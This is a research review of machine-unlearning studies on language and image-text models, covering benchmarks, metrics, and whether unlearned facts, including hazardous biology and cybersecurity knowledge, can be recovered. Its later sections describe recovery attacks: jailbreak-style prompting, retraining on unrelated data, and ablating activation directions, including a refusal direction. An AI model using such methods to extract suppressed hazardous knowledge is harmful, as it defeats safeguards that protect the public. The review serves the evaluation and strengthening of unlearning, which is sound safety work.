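In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) compared unlearning facts learned in pretraining with unlearning facts added by fine-tuning. To build their benchmark, DUET (also known as DUAL), they turned 57,000 facts from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, into questions. They kept the 28,600 that the base model Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, counting an answer as correct if a language model rated its meaning as close enough to the reference. They ranked the facts by how widely Wikipedia links to the things involved. The capital of Poland scores 2,435, and the founder of Welch's, the juice company, scores 44.

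The experiment unlearned the same facts from the released model and from a copy first fine-tuned with LoRA on all 28,600 questions. The main results concern questions about cities. The forget sets were the 5% most popular and the 5% rarest facts (482 each), and another 500 questions measured what the model retained. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO.

The main measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the reference answer, with gaps allowed. The recall version, which TOFU uses, divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference. If the reference is "High Court of Australia" and the model answers "Supreme Court of Australia", three of the four words match, so the wrong answer scores 0.75. Borisiuk and colleagues therefore also had a second language model,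 from DeepSeek, judge each answer's accuracy against the reference.

The table gives scores before and after unlearning, at one learning rate (the size of each training step):

| Forget set and method | Starting model | Word overlap | Judged accuracy | Judged accuracy on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, gradient ascent | Released | 0.766 → 0.918 | 0.915 → 0.804 | 0.839 → 0.752 |
| Popular, gradient ascent | Fine-tuned | 0.935 → 0.206 | 0.862 → 0.261 | 0.862 → 0.555 |
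| Popular, NPO | Released | 0.766 → 0.922 | 0.915 → 0.793 | 0.839 → 0.823 |
| Popular, NPO | Fine-tuned | 0.935 → 0.364 | 0.862 → 0.276 | 0.862 → 0.683 |
| Rare, gradient ascent | Released | 0.691 → 0.476 | 0.584 → 0.368 | 0.839 → 0.670 |
| Rare, gradient ascent | Fine-tuned | 0.987 → 0.350 | 0.773 → 0.507 | 0.862 → 0.842 |

The first row is surprising because gradient ascent on popular facts increased the overlap between the released model's answers and the references. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that the unlearning signal acts as further fine-tuning on familiar material. They call the effect "relearning", a term that elsewhere means the return of knowledge through training after unlearning. But judged accuracy fell in the same run, from 0.915 to 0.804, so whether the released model got better or slightly worse depends on the metric. The fine-tuned model's judged accuracy fell much further,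 from 0.862 to 0.261, so the two models respond very differently.

The proposed explanation also fits poorly with the method, since gradient ascent lowers the probability of the reference answers and fine-tuning raises it. A change in the length of the answers seems at least as likely. The paper doesn't specify which version of ROUGE-L it uses, and a common one penalises extra words. Under that version, "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" scores 0.29 against the reference "Warsaw", while the single word scores 1. The scores before unlearning also support this explanation. Fine-tuning raised overlap on popular facts from 0.766 to 0.935 while judged accuracy fell from 0.915 to 0.862, so it seems to have taught the model the wording of the answers more than the facts. When Borisiuk and colleagues tried a method based on self-distillation, in which a model learns from an adjusted version of its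 own outputs, the released model's overlap on popular facts stayed between 0.753 and 0.780.

The judge is also imperfect. Before unlearning, it rated the fine-tuned model's answers on rare facts at only 0.773, even though they matched the references almost word for word (0.987). Still, it is the better measure of whether the answer to a city question names the right city.

By the judge's scores, gradient ascent removed similar shares of the two models' accuracy on rare facts, 37% for the released model and 34% for the fine-tuned one, and the released model ended up with lower accuracy. The advantage of fine-tuning first was in retention, as the released model lost 17 points on retained facts and the fine-tuned model lost only two. For popular facts, the fine-tuned model lost far more of its retained knowledge than the released model did. Borisiuk and colleagues report that fine-tuning first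 improves retention by 10% to 50%, but at this learning rate that holds only for the rare facts.

Two of their checks limit how far the result generalises. In one, they fine-tuned all the weights instead of a LoRA add-on, then unlearned popular facts with NPO at the same learning rate. The model forgot almost nothing, with overlap going from 0.998 to 0.997, though doubling the learning rate brought it down to 0.214. In the other, they repeated the main experiment on Gemma-7B. Under gradient difference, the released Gemma model forgot popular facts without any sign of relearning, with overlap falling from 0.698 to 0.141, while the fine-tuned one barely changed, from 0.994 to 0.965. They describe the Gemma results as qualitatively similar to Llama's, but under gradient difference the released and fine-tuned models rank in the opposite order. Qwen2.5-7B behaved more like Llama.

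Some of the difference may be due to how much unlearning changed each model. At the same learning rate, the activations of the released Llama model changed less than those of the fine-tuned one. The average cosine similarity between activations before and after unlearning, where 1 means no change in direction, was 0.982 for the released model and 0.958 for the fine-tuned one with gradient ascent on popular facts, and 0.996 and 0.967 with NPO.

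### What the fine-tuned model lost

DUET has no group of facts that came only from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trained the model again on facts it had already learned in pretraining, so it isn't obvious what unlearning removed.

After unlearning, judged accuracy on popular facts dropped to 0.261, compared with 0.915 for the base model. Merely undoing the fine-tuning would have returned accuracy to the base model's level, so unlearning also interfered with answers the model could give before fine-tuning. The base model's knowledge is still recoverable because both the fine-tuning and the unlearning used LoRA, and removing the LoRA adapters restores the released model and its original accuracy.

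Fine-tuning may have strengthened the facts in a part of the network that unlearning could then reach, or it may have given the model one standard way of answering such questions, which unlearning blocked while leaving others open. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by fine-tuning the model on similar questions about other cities and then unlearning the facts about the original cities. If forgetting became just as easy, the benefit would come from practice with the question format rather than from being taught the facts again.

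Borisiuk and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the facts before unlearning them, because this makes unlearning smoother and easier to control. That may be reasonable for a company that wants lower scores on its own tests. But a company that wants to remove a model's knowledge of a person would first be teaching the model about that person, and it would need better evidence than these scores that the original knowledge was also removed.

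### Real and invented faces

Chew and colleagues' benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that image-and-text models know from pretraining. For comparison, it adds 40 invented people, with faces and biographies, and 40 invented landmarks, which models could only have learned about through fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on the invented material, then tracked how quickly each kind of knowledge disappeared during unlearning. Each concept has five images for unlearning and ten others for testing, so a model can't pass by forgetting only the images used for unlearning.

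With NPO and identical settings, performance on the invented faces and landmarks dropped sharply within the first epoch, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly in both models. Averaged over the eight training-based methods, performance still fell more on the invented items, but the gap is smaller because some methods remove almost nothing and others severely damage the model.

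This is a better comparison than DUET for the question of where knowledge came from, although the origin of the facts is not the only difference. The models learned the invented facts recently, through LoRA, from a small set of questions like those used for unlearning, and unlearning used LoRA again. They had met the real landmarks in all sorts of text and pictures. If the invented facts had been as old, as frequent and as varied as the real ones, they might have lasted as long. (At least one invented landmark is also not quite invented. The questions include an Opal Tower in Sydney, where a real apartment building has that name.)

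Using identical settings can also make a comparison misleading, as another GEMMU result shows. On LLaVA, RMU clearly beats KL Min at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, but KL Min wins by a wide margin at five times that rate. Chew and colleagues rightly conclude that each method needs its own settings. Each kind of knowledge may need its own settings too, so a slow decline at one learning rate doesn't show that a fact is harder to remove at every rate. It would be more informative to compare how much other knowledge a model loses for the same amount of forgetting.

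In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of general ability in the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, using MMBench, a test of skills such as recognising objects and reading charts. They fine-tuned the model on 100 invented people and then made it unlearn 50 of them. Separately, they chose 45 celebrities whom the model already knew well and made it unlearn 20. Removing the invented people lowered the MMBench score by at most about 10% of its original value, while removing the celebrities lowered it by over 90%.

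The gap is so large that something besides pretraining probably contributed. Kawakami and colleagues report using LoRA for the invented people but don't mention it for the celebrities. If they updated all the weights for the celebrities, the two runs differed in method as well as subject. Others have unlearned pretrained knowledge with much less damage to the model's other abilities. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied four methods to 250 real people, places, films and other entities in Qwen3-VL-8B. With LoRA, the score on a broad test of image understanding stayed within 0.6% of the original, and the largest drop they highlighted was on science questions, from 74.3 to 68.5. But those models still answered most of the questions whose answers they should have forgotten, so the damage was smaller partly because the forgetting was incomplete.

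### The cost of forgetting as a theorem

Chew and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that forgetting pretrained knowledge must involve a tradeoff. Let $s_{\text{target}}(\theta)$ measure the target-concept knowledge of a model with weights $\theta$, and let $s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta)$ measure its knowledge of the concepts it should keep. Forgetting succeeds when the target score is at most a threshold $\tau$. The base model's weights are $\theta_0$.

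Their Proposition 1 has two parts. For knowledge added by fine-tuning, the base already scores below the threshold, so the fine-tuner can return to $\theta_0$ and lose nothing compared with the base. For pretrained knowledge, the base scores too high by some amount $\gamma = s_{\text{target}}(\theta_0) - \tau$, and any successful unlearned model near the base must lose some of the knowledge it should keep. If $C$ is the drop in the retained score, then

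$$C \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu d^2 - \varepsilon_0 d, \qquad d = \gamma / K$$

Here $d$ is the shortest distance the weights must move. The constants $K$, $\mu$ and $\varepsilon_0$ come from three assumptions, under which the bound is always positive.

For example, if the base model scores 0.9 on the target and the threshold is 0.3, then $\gamma = 0.6$.

The first assumption is that the target score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance the weights move. With $K = 2$, lowering the score by 0.6 requires moving the weights at least 0.3.

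Under the second assumption, the retained score at $\theta_0$ improves by at most $\varepsilon_0$ per unit of distance in any direction. With $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$, a move of 0.3 can gain at most 0.03.

The third assumption adds a penalty of at least $\mu/2$ times the squared distance, whichever way the weights move. With $\mu = 4$, the penalty is $4 \times 0.3^2 / 2 = 0.18$. The retained score therefore falls by at least $0.18 - 0.03 = 0.15$. Larger moves are worse, because the penalty grows with the square of the distance and the possible gain only in proportion to it. (The bound is positive only if $\varepsilon_0$ is less than $\mu\gamma/2K$, which is 0.6 here.)

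The bound depends almost entirely on the third assumption, that every change to the weights harms the retained knowledge. The two-weight model from the classifier experiments is a counterexample. Only the forget input uses its second weight, so setting that weight to zero removes the answer for that input and leaves the retained prediction unchanged. A large network has billions of weights, and some changes to them may affect what it knows about one celebrity and almost nothing else. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and present the bound as conditional. The bound formalizes the idea that pretrained facts are entangled with one another, but it isn't evidence that they are.

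Reverting to the base, the option in the first part of the proposition, also removes everything else that fine-tuning added, including the invented people whom the model was supposed to remember. The proposition treats this as being without loss only because it measures loss from the base and not from the fine-tuned model. More importantly, reverting removes nothing that the base already knew, which was the retailer's problem with the singer. In DUET, reverting the fine-tuned model would bring back the released model's answers about popular cities. If the base knows the target, the second part of the proposition applies, whatever fine-tuning added.

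### Facts that pretraining repeated often

The singer's albums appear in many documents, while a private person's address may appear in only one. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether this difference in frequency matters by controlling it. They trained small GPT-2 models, with between 20 million and 210 million weights, from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. The biographies of about a sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the others. The training data also included questions about half of the people. The trained models correctly answered around 80% of the questions about the other half, so they had learned to extract facts that appeared only in biographies.

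The researchers then unlearned the answers to questions about particular people, such as where they worked. In the smallest model, accuracy on those questions fell below 20% for frequent and infrequent people alike. But when the model had to complete a sentence from the biography, it kept about 20 percentage points more accuracy for the frequent people, a difference that testing only the answers would have missed. Training the model to answer "I don't know" was even less effective, as accuracy on biography completion never fell below 98% for either group.

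The same frequency effect appeared at every model size and with a variant of NPO. Under gradient ascent, larger models also lost the ability to answer the questions while keeping more of the biographies. This trend is discouraging if it continues at the sizes companies use.

The experimenters set the frequencies and generated the people at random, so some other unusual feature of famous people is unlikely to explain the result. The extra copies varied in wording, however, so repetition and variety increased together. Variety is unlikely to be the cause. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned models on invented facts and found that a fact was easier to unlearn when the model had learned it from several paraphrases rather than a single description. Unlearning was harder when the fact appeared in the same passage as facts the model should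 keep. Encyclopaedia articles combine facts in this way, but Wu and colleagues leave pretrained knowledge to future work.

Krishnan and colleagues then tested OLMo-7B, whose pretraining corpus is public. For questions about capital cities, who wrote particular books and assorted Wikipedia facts, they counted how often the subject and the answer occurred within 200 tokens of each other in that corpus. The median count in the most frequent third was at least 100 times that in the least frequent third. For a similar loss of general ability, the model forgot the frequent facts less than the infrequent ones. Even when it stopped producing a frequent answer, it could still recognise that answer, scoring above 99% on a test that asked whether a given answer was true or false.

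The popularity results from DUET's developers are harder to interpret. In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models on 11,600 questions, then unlearned the most and least popular ones. They conclude that popular facts are harder to remove. But before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model's word overlap was 0.536 on popular facts and only 0.051 on rare ones, so it hardly knew the rare facts until it was fine-tuned on them. The experiment therefore compares facts learned in pretraining with facts added by fine-tuning as much as it compares popular facts with rare ones.

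Some scores also don't support the conclusion. The following figures measure word overlap for the 8-billion-parameter model after it unlearned a tenth of the facts. Before unlearning, every score was between 0.969 and 1.

| Method | Rare facts, forgotten | Retained | Popular facts, forgotten | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.633 | 0.867 | 0.191 | 0.409 |
| Gradient difference | 0.852 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
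| NPO | 0.763 | 0.936 | 0.411 | 0.831 |
| RMU | 0.726 | 0.622 | 0.882 | 0.596 |

Popular facts are harder to remove than rare ones under gradient difference and RMU. Under gradient ascent and NPO, scores fall further on popular facts than on rare ones, but the model also loses more of the knowledge it should retain. "Harder to remove cleanly" fits these numbers better than "harder to remove". Even that is debatable for NPO, since the retention loss was roughly proportional to the amount removed. The model lost 59 points on popular facts and 16 on retained knowledge, compared with 21 and 5 for rare facts.

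Krishnan and colleagues could count occurrences in the pretraining data because OLMo's developers published their corpus. Most fine-tuners who want to account for frequency have to guess it from a proxy such as Wikipedia traffic, which is a poor guide for a private person whose details have been copied many times across the web.

### Forgetting by name and by picture

A model that handles images can recall a fact from a name or a face, and unlearning often affects the two kinds of recall unequally. GEMMU includes questions in both forms. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the real concepts it should have forgotten.

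| Method | LLaVA, image | LLaVA, text | Qwen, image | Qwen, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 74.9 | 79.9 | 88.8 | 86.3 |
| RMU | 4.5 | 74.1 | 2.5 | 83.9 |
| SCRUB | 19.2 | 75.2 | 3.1 | 41.2 |
| Gradient difference | 4.3 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 31.1 |
| NPO | 72.1 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 66.2 |

After RMU, LLaVA almost never correctly answers questions about a landmark shown in a photograph, but it does nearly as well as before when the question names the landmark. Chew and colleagues describe this as removing the association between appearance and knowledge while leaving the concept. The facts are still attached to the name, so they are residual associations, and a differently worded question is enough to find them. RMU would rank among the best methods on a benchmark that tested only images.

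Chew and colleagues classify gradient difference as removing the whole concept because both scores collapse, but the scores don't fully support this. The questions in the paper's published examples have four options, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25% by guessing. A score of 0% or 4% suggests that the model avoids the correct option or no longer gives a usable answer, and a model trained without the concept would do neither. The method also cut LLaVA's accuracy on image questions about retained concepts from 72.3% to 48.5%. Chew and colleagues conclude that none of the nine methods solves the problem.

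Kawakami and colleagues saw a similar imbalance. Gradient ascent reduced LLaVA's accuracy on image questions about the forgotten people from 78.0% to 9.6%, but on text questions only from 76.8% to 35.2%. To test whether the method was just breaking the link between the image encoder and the language model, they updated the language model alone. Image accuracy then fell only to 24.8%, and text accuracy fell to 33.2%. Damage to the link therefore accounts for part of the gap, but accuracy still fell less on text questions.

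In those experiments, text was the route that survived. Liu and colleagues found that the answer depends on how one unlearns. They trained separate models to forget the same facts from text alone or from text with images, then tested both with both kinds of question. The most effective method, NPO applied to all the weights, gave these accuracies on Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Unlearned from | Text questions | Image questions |
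|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 85.1 | 82.6 |
| Text | 49.8 | 71.0 |
| Images with text | 62.9 | 45.2 |

Forgetting transferred only partly between images and text, and it transferred better from images to text than from text to images. This held for all four methods, with both LoRA and full updates. The difference matters because a deletion request will probably arrive as a name and a list of facts. A fine-tuner who unlearns from that text and tests only with text questions would see accuracy fall by 35 points, but would miss that it fell by less than 12 points when users upload a photograph.

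One example concerns Taylor Swift's birthplace, West Reading, Pennsylvania. After text-only unlearning with NPO, the model replied that it didn't know the exact location when the question named her. It still answered "West Reading" when it was shown her picture and asked where the person was born.

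## Whether unlearned facts can be recovered from language models

After unlearning, one model still revealed Taylor Swift's birthplace when shown a photograph of her. If pictures and reworded questions don't get the model to give a fact, researchers can still try to recover it by training the model further or restoring parts of the original network.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

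In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) randomly split facts into a set T, which an attacker may use, and a set V, which the attacker never sees. They unlearned both sets, retrained the model on T, and measured its accuracy on V, so that the retraining would not teach the model the answers it was tested on.

This works only if the facts are independent. Learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. If a model retrained on the first fact then gets the second right, the second must already have been in the weights, so unlearning had only suppressed it.

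Deeb and Roger define full removal with information theory. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, treated as something that could have been different, $\theta$ the weights after the original training, and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity tells you nothing about the other. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 and not 1948, the unlearned weights should look no different. Nobody can calculate this for a model with eight billion weights, so accuracy on V stands in for it.

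The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Three covered things the model had learned in pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, academic subjects from the MMLU test, and hazardous science from WMDP with overlapping questions removed. The fourth covered random birth years for invented people, which the model first learned through fine-tuning. Each test used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for measuring recovery. Unlearning used plain statements of the facts, while retraining and testing used multiple choice.

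Deeb and Roger tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each tuned to cost at most 5% of the model's accuracy on retained material. They then calculated

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

The recovery rate for facts from pretraining was above 88% with every method. This slightly overstates the recovery because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one scored 70.4% after retraining, the recovery rate would be 88%, but only 83% of the accuracy above chance would have returned. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. On the historical years, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the forgotten years.

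Real facts are rarely as independent as the test requires. If unlearning removes the year of Juan Carlos's accession but leaves the fact that Franco died in November 1975, the model could still infer the year. Some of the recovered answers may therefore be inferences from knowledge that nobody tried to remove, though this is unlikely to explain most of them.

Deeb and Roger checked that the test can find hidden knowledge by building a model known to contain it. They taught the model the invented birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then unlearned some of those years by changing only the second half, which left the layers that held the facts unchanged. Accuracy on the unlearned years fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the rest back up to 83%.

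### Why the invented birthdays were different

In the main experiment, the results for the birthdays differed from those for the pretrained facts. The recovery rate stayed below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but was still high after RMU. Deeb and Roger also retrained a Llama model that had never learned any of the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2% on V. So if the fine-tuned model scored close to 100% before unlearning, its score after either of the two successful methods and retraining was about the same as that of a model that had never learned the birthdays.

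Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that later training can easily reverse. They warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it would be on pretrained knowledge. DUET and GEMMU also compared the two kinds of knowledge, but measured how far scores fell, not whether the knowledge came back.

The evidence for this difference is thin because it comes from one dataset. An early version of that dataset accidentally gave some people two different birthdays, and retraining recovered the facts with that version but not with the corrected one. The birthdays also differ from the other facts in both their origin and their content, which is random and unrelated to anything else the model learned, so either difference could explain the result. Mixing invented birthdays into a pretraining corpus and repeating the test could separate these explanations.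 The small GPT-2 models that Krishnan and colleagues pretrained on invented biographies would be a good place to start because they require little compute.

### Which parts of the network change

Retraining can show that the facts are still in the weights, but not where. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for them by restoring one kind of component at a time. In the key-value picture of an MLP layer, its output is

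$$M = m\,W_V$$

where the rows of $W_V$ are "value vectors", which hold the stored content, and the coefficients in $m$ set how strongly the layer uses each vector for the text at hand. A model could lose a fact because its value vectors changed, because the coefficients no longer select them, or because attention no longer carries the right information between words.

Hong and colleagues unlearned ten well-known concepts from each of two models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, using gradient difference and DPO (direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another). The training texts came from OLMo's pretraining corpus and a public reproduction of LLaMA's, so the unlearning aimed to remove knowledge learned in pretraining. They then restored the original value vectors, coefficients or attention outputs, five layers at a time, and compared the model's next-token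 scores with those of the original model. A recovery score of 1 means the two models' scores match, and 0 means restoring the component had no effect.

Restoring the value vectors gave scores below 0.001 in every layer of both models. Restoring attention outputs raised the score above 0.3, and restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers raised it to at least 0.8. Restoring coefficients and attention outputs together raised it above 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the stored content in place and changes how the model retrieves it.

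The score for the value vectors isn't strong evidence by itself. A value vector affects the output only in proportion to its coefficient, so if unlearning has lowered the coefficient to near zero, restoring the vector will do almost nothing, whether or not it was damaged. The combined restoration is more convincing because it used the value vectors as unlearning had left them, and they still produced nearly the original output once the coefficients were restored. In those layers, at least, the content must have been largely intact.

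But the restored coefficients came from the original model, so restoring them doesn't show that the unlearned model could still find the answer by itself. The bird features copied into image classifiers had the same limitation. Retraining on T avoids this problem because it copies nothing from the original model.

In a study of individual neurons, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that had been unlearned on WMDP's cybersecurity material. They also found that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers, instead of asking for a letter from A to D. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked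 the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

According to 新智元, gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods let the answer form about halfway through the network and then suppress it near the output. This fits the earlier study, in which late-layer coefficients were important. With the methods that score lowest on the ordinary test, text about cybersecurity instead disrupts the model's internal processing. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes what a model does.

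For two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing a single direction of change from the activations raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. One direction can't encode the answers to hundreds of questions, so the answers must have come from the rest of the network.

### Questions about two invented authors

If fine-tuning makes only shallow changes, facts that the base model never saw should be easy to remove. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested this with strategic prompts in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU's 200 invented authors and applied six unlearning methods. Four changed the weights: NPO, its simplified version SimNPO, AltPO (which also rewards plausible alternative answers) and RMU. The other two changed only the prompt.

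Their standard measure was forget quality, the p-value of TOFU's statistical test against the reference model. A value near 1 means the test detected no difference. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO scored between 0.919 and 0.999 whether the model had to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. RMU scored between 0.466 and 0.765. The two prompt-based methods scored below 0.01 with 20 authors, so Gupta and colleagues left them out of the next stage.

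A second language model then wrote prompts to recover the facts and revised those that failed. The prompts used techniques such as role-play, claims of authority, hypothetical framings, multiple choice and unfinished passages to complete. They covered 40 questions about two authors. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it contained, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

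| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The model scored almost perfectly on forget quality, the standard measure, yet its recovery rate was only 13 points below that of a model that had unlearned nothing. Elaborate prompts weren't needed, since prompts that asked the question almost directly succeeded between 77.5% and 82.5% of the time. The high forget quality is less surprising given that a statistical test on only 40 questions can easily miss a real difference, and a high p-value doesn't prove that two models are the same.

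The recovery rates are probably too high. Gupta and colleagues' main example asks for the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which is Kuwait City, and another asks for his gender. A model that had never heard of him could guess both from his name, and the study reports no attack on such a model. The automated judge also makes mistakes. One of the researchers checked ten answers by hand and found that the judge had classified seven correctly. In one of the other three, the model said Al-Kuwaiti's father was an architect and his mother a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, and the judge still scored the answer 0.739.

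However, guessing can't explain some recovered answers. One unlearned model correctly named the Prix Goncourt as the award won by Al-Kuwaiti, one of TOFU's fictional authors. Another reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how a second fictional author's parents had influenced his writing. Neither man was in the base model's training data, so even knowledge that came only from fine-tuning can survive unlearning.

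### Relearning from harmless text

Deployers often fine-tune a model for their own purposes, which can accidentally restore facts that an earlier organisation had made it unlearn. This risk appears to depend less on whether the new training text covers a related topic than researchers had assumed. In BLUR, an earlier benchmark, training on closely related text restored more than training on loosely related text did. But *Rethinking Benign Relearning* points out that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so some models had trained for more steps than others. With equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the nonsense filler text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as descriptions of the characters.

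The study then compared topic with sentence structure. A Llama-2 model unlearned ten TOFU authors and was tested on whether it would again give their full names when asked, for example, who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember. The second set resembled the test questions far more, scoring 0.45 against 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1 based on how few single-character edits turn one text into another.

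Training on similar sentences restored more names than training on related topics, whether the names had been unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, further training on the same authors restored none of the names, even though the training text contained them. Training on similar questions about other authors restored the names within a few steps. An answer counted only if it contained the exact full name, which rules out most lucky guesses.

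A likely reason is that unlearning mostly taught the model not to complete a particular kind of sentence. Training on more sentences of that kind undoes this, for the forgotten authors as well as the others. Gradient measurements support this explanation, since training on the similar sentences moved the weights in almost the same direction as training on the forgotten ones would have. The paper's remedy is to paraphrase the forget set in many ways before unlearning, which made relearning weaker and forgetting faster.

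Similar structure isn't necessary for relearning, though. An August 2026 analysis, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, took six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned hazardous biology and fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives their accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where the original model scored 73.2%, and on MMLU, as a check of general knowledge.

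| Method | Biology, before | Biology, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 57.1 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |

School mathematics contains no biology, so the RMU model's 41-point gain must have come from knowledge it had kept. ILU, an addition meant to help unlearning survive later fine-tuning, seems to have reduced the recovery. The model trained with IDK-AP, which teaches it to reply that it doesn't know, recovered least. In the last row, unlearning by gradient difference had left the model at chance on MMLU too, and fine-tuning restored both scores, so the gain in biology may be part of a general recovery.

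### When a recovered answer isn't knowledge

In the same analysis, removing one direction from the activations of two of the unlearned models raised their multiple-choice accuracy from 28.0% to 53.9% for RMU and from 34.3% to 57.9% for ILU-RMU. The direction was chosen by comparing the original and unlearned models on biology text. Higher scores can also come from a model picking the right letter for no good reason, so both models were asked to explain their answers. Among the questions whose answers changed, the explanation supported the right choice only 40% of the time for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. The other explanations contradicted the answer, made no sense or were irrelevant.

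On questions that the models had answered correctly both before and after the change, the explanation supported the answer only 63% and 60% of the time. Poor explanations were therefore partly a general weakness of these damaged models, and they don't show that more than half of the recovery was false. Relative to this baseline, the recovered answers were about two-thirds as well supported for RMU and four-fifths for ILU-RMU. The baseline is itself unreliable, because the samples were small and the RMU model scored barely above chance at the start, so many of its correct answers were probably lucky. NPO is the clearest warning, because removing a direction raised its biology score to 56.4% even though the model wrote incoherent text whatever the question.

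The analysis also tested whether the models were just refusing to answer. In ILU-RMU, the only model where this test worked properly, removing the direction responsible for refusals cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0%. Accuracy on the biology questions didn't improve, so whatever suppresses the knowledge in that model is separate from ordinary refusal.

Better unlearning methods may also leave less to recover. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations*, argue that most methods fail because they change representations that the model uses for many kinds of text. Later training on almost anything can then restore those representations, and the facts with them. Their method, CIR, finds the directions in the activations and gradients that are common across the training text and removes them before calculating the weight update, which makes the update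 more specific to the facts being unlearned. They report that when CIR was used on hazardous biology and cybersecurity facts in Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning attacks recovered much less knowledge than with earlier methods, and the model's other abilities suffered less.

CIR's explanation fits the evidence from the mathematics problems and from the single directions in K-FADE and CUT. It also makes the method harder to test. Deeb and Roger warn that their test could miss facts that a method has hidden in separate parts of the network, because retraining on some would not uncover the others. This matters more when the changes are more specific to each fact. CIR's results are a good reason to think that removal can be made more durable, but resisting one kind of attack doesn't show that the facts have been deleted.

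### What a fair recovery test needs

The most useful addition to these experiments would be a model that never learned the facts and goes through the same attack. The proportion recovered would then be

$$\frac{a_{\text{unlearned}} - a_{\text{never taught}}}{a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{never taught}}}$$

where each $a$ is accuracy after the attack. The figures for NPO in Gupta and colleagues' study were 72.8% for the unlearned model and 87.5% for the original. If a model that had never read about the two authors scored 40% on the same prompts, NPO would have left 69% of the knowledge recoverable. If it scored 70%, the figure would be 16%. The published results can't distinguish these cases.

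An attack that tests for unlearned facts must not teach the model those facts. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, found that some evaluations add so much new information that they re-teach the model during the test, and that results vary widely between tasks. Retraining the model on facts independent of those being tested avoids most of the re-teaching. Testing several kinds of facts, using several attacks and searching thoroughly for effective attack settings helps with the variation. Deeb and Roger recovered the knowledge from a model designed to resist fine-tuning, but only after trying many learning rates.

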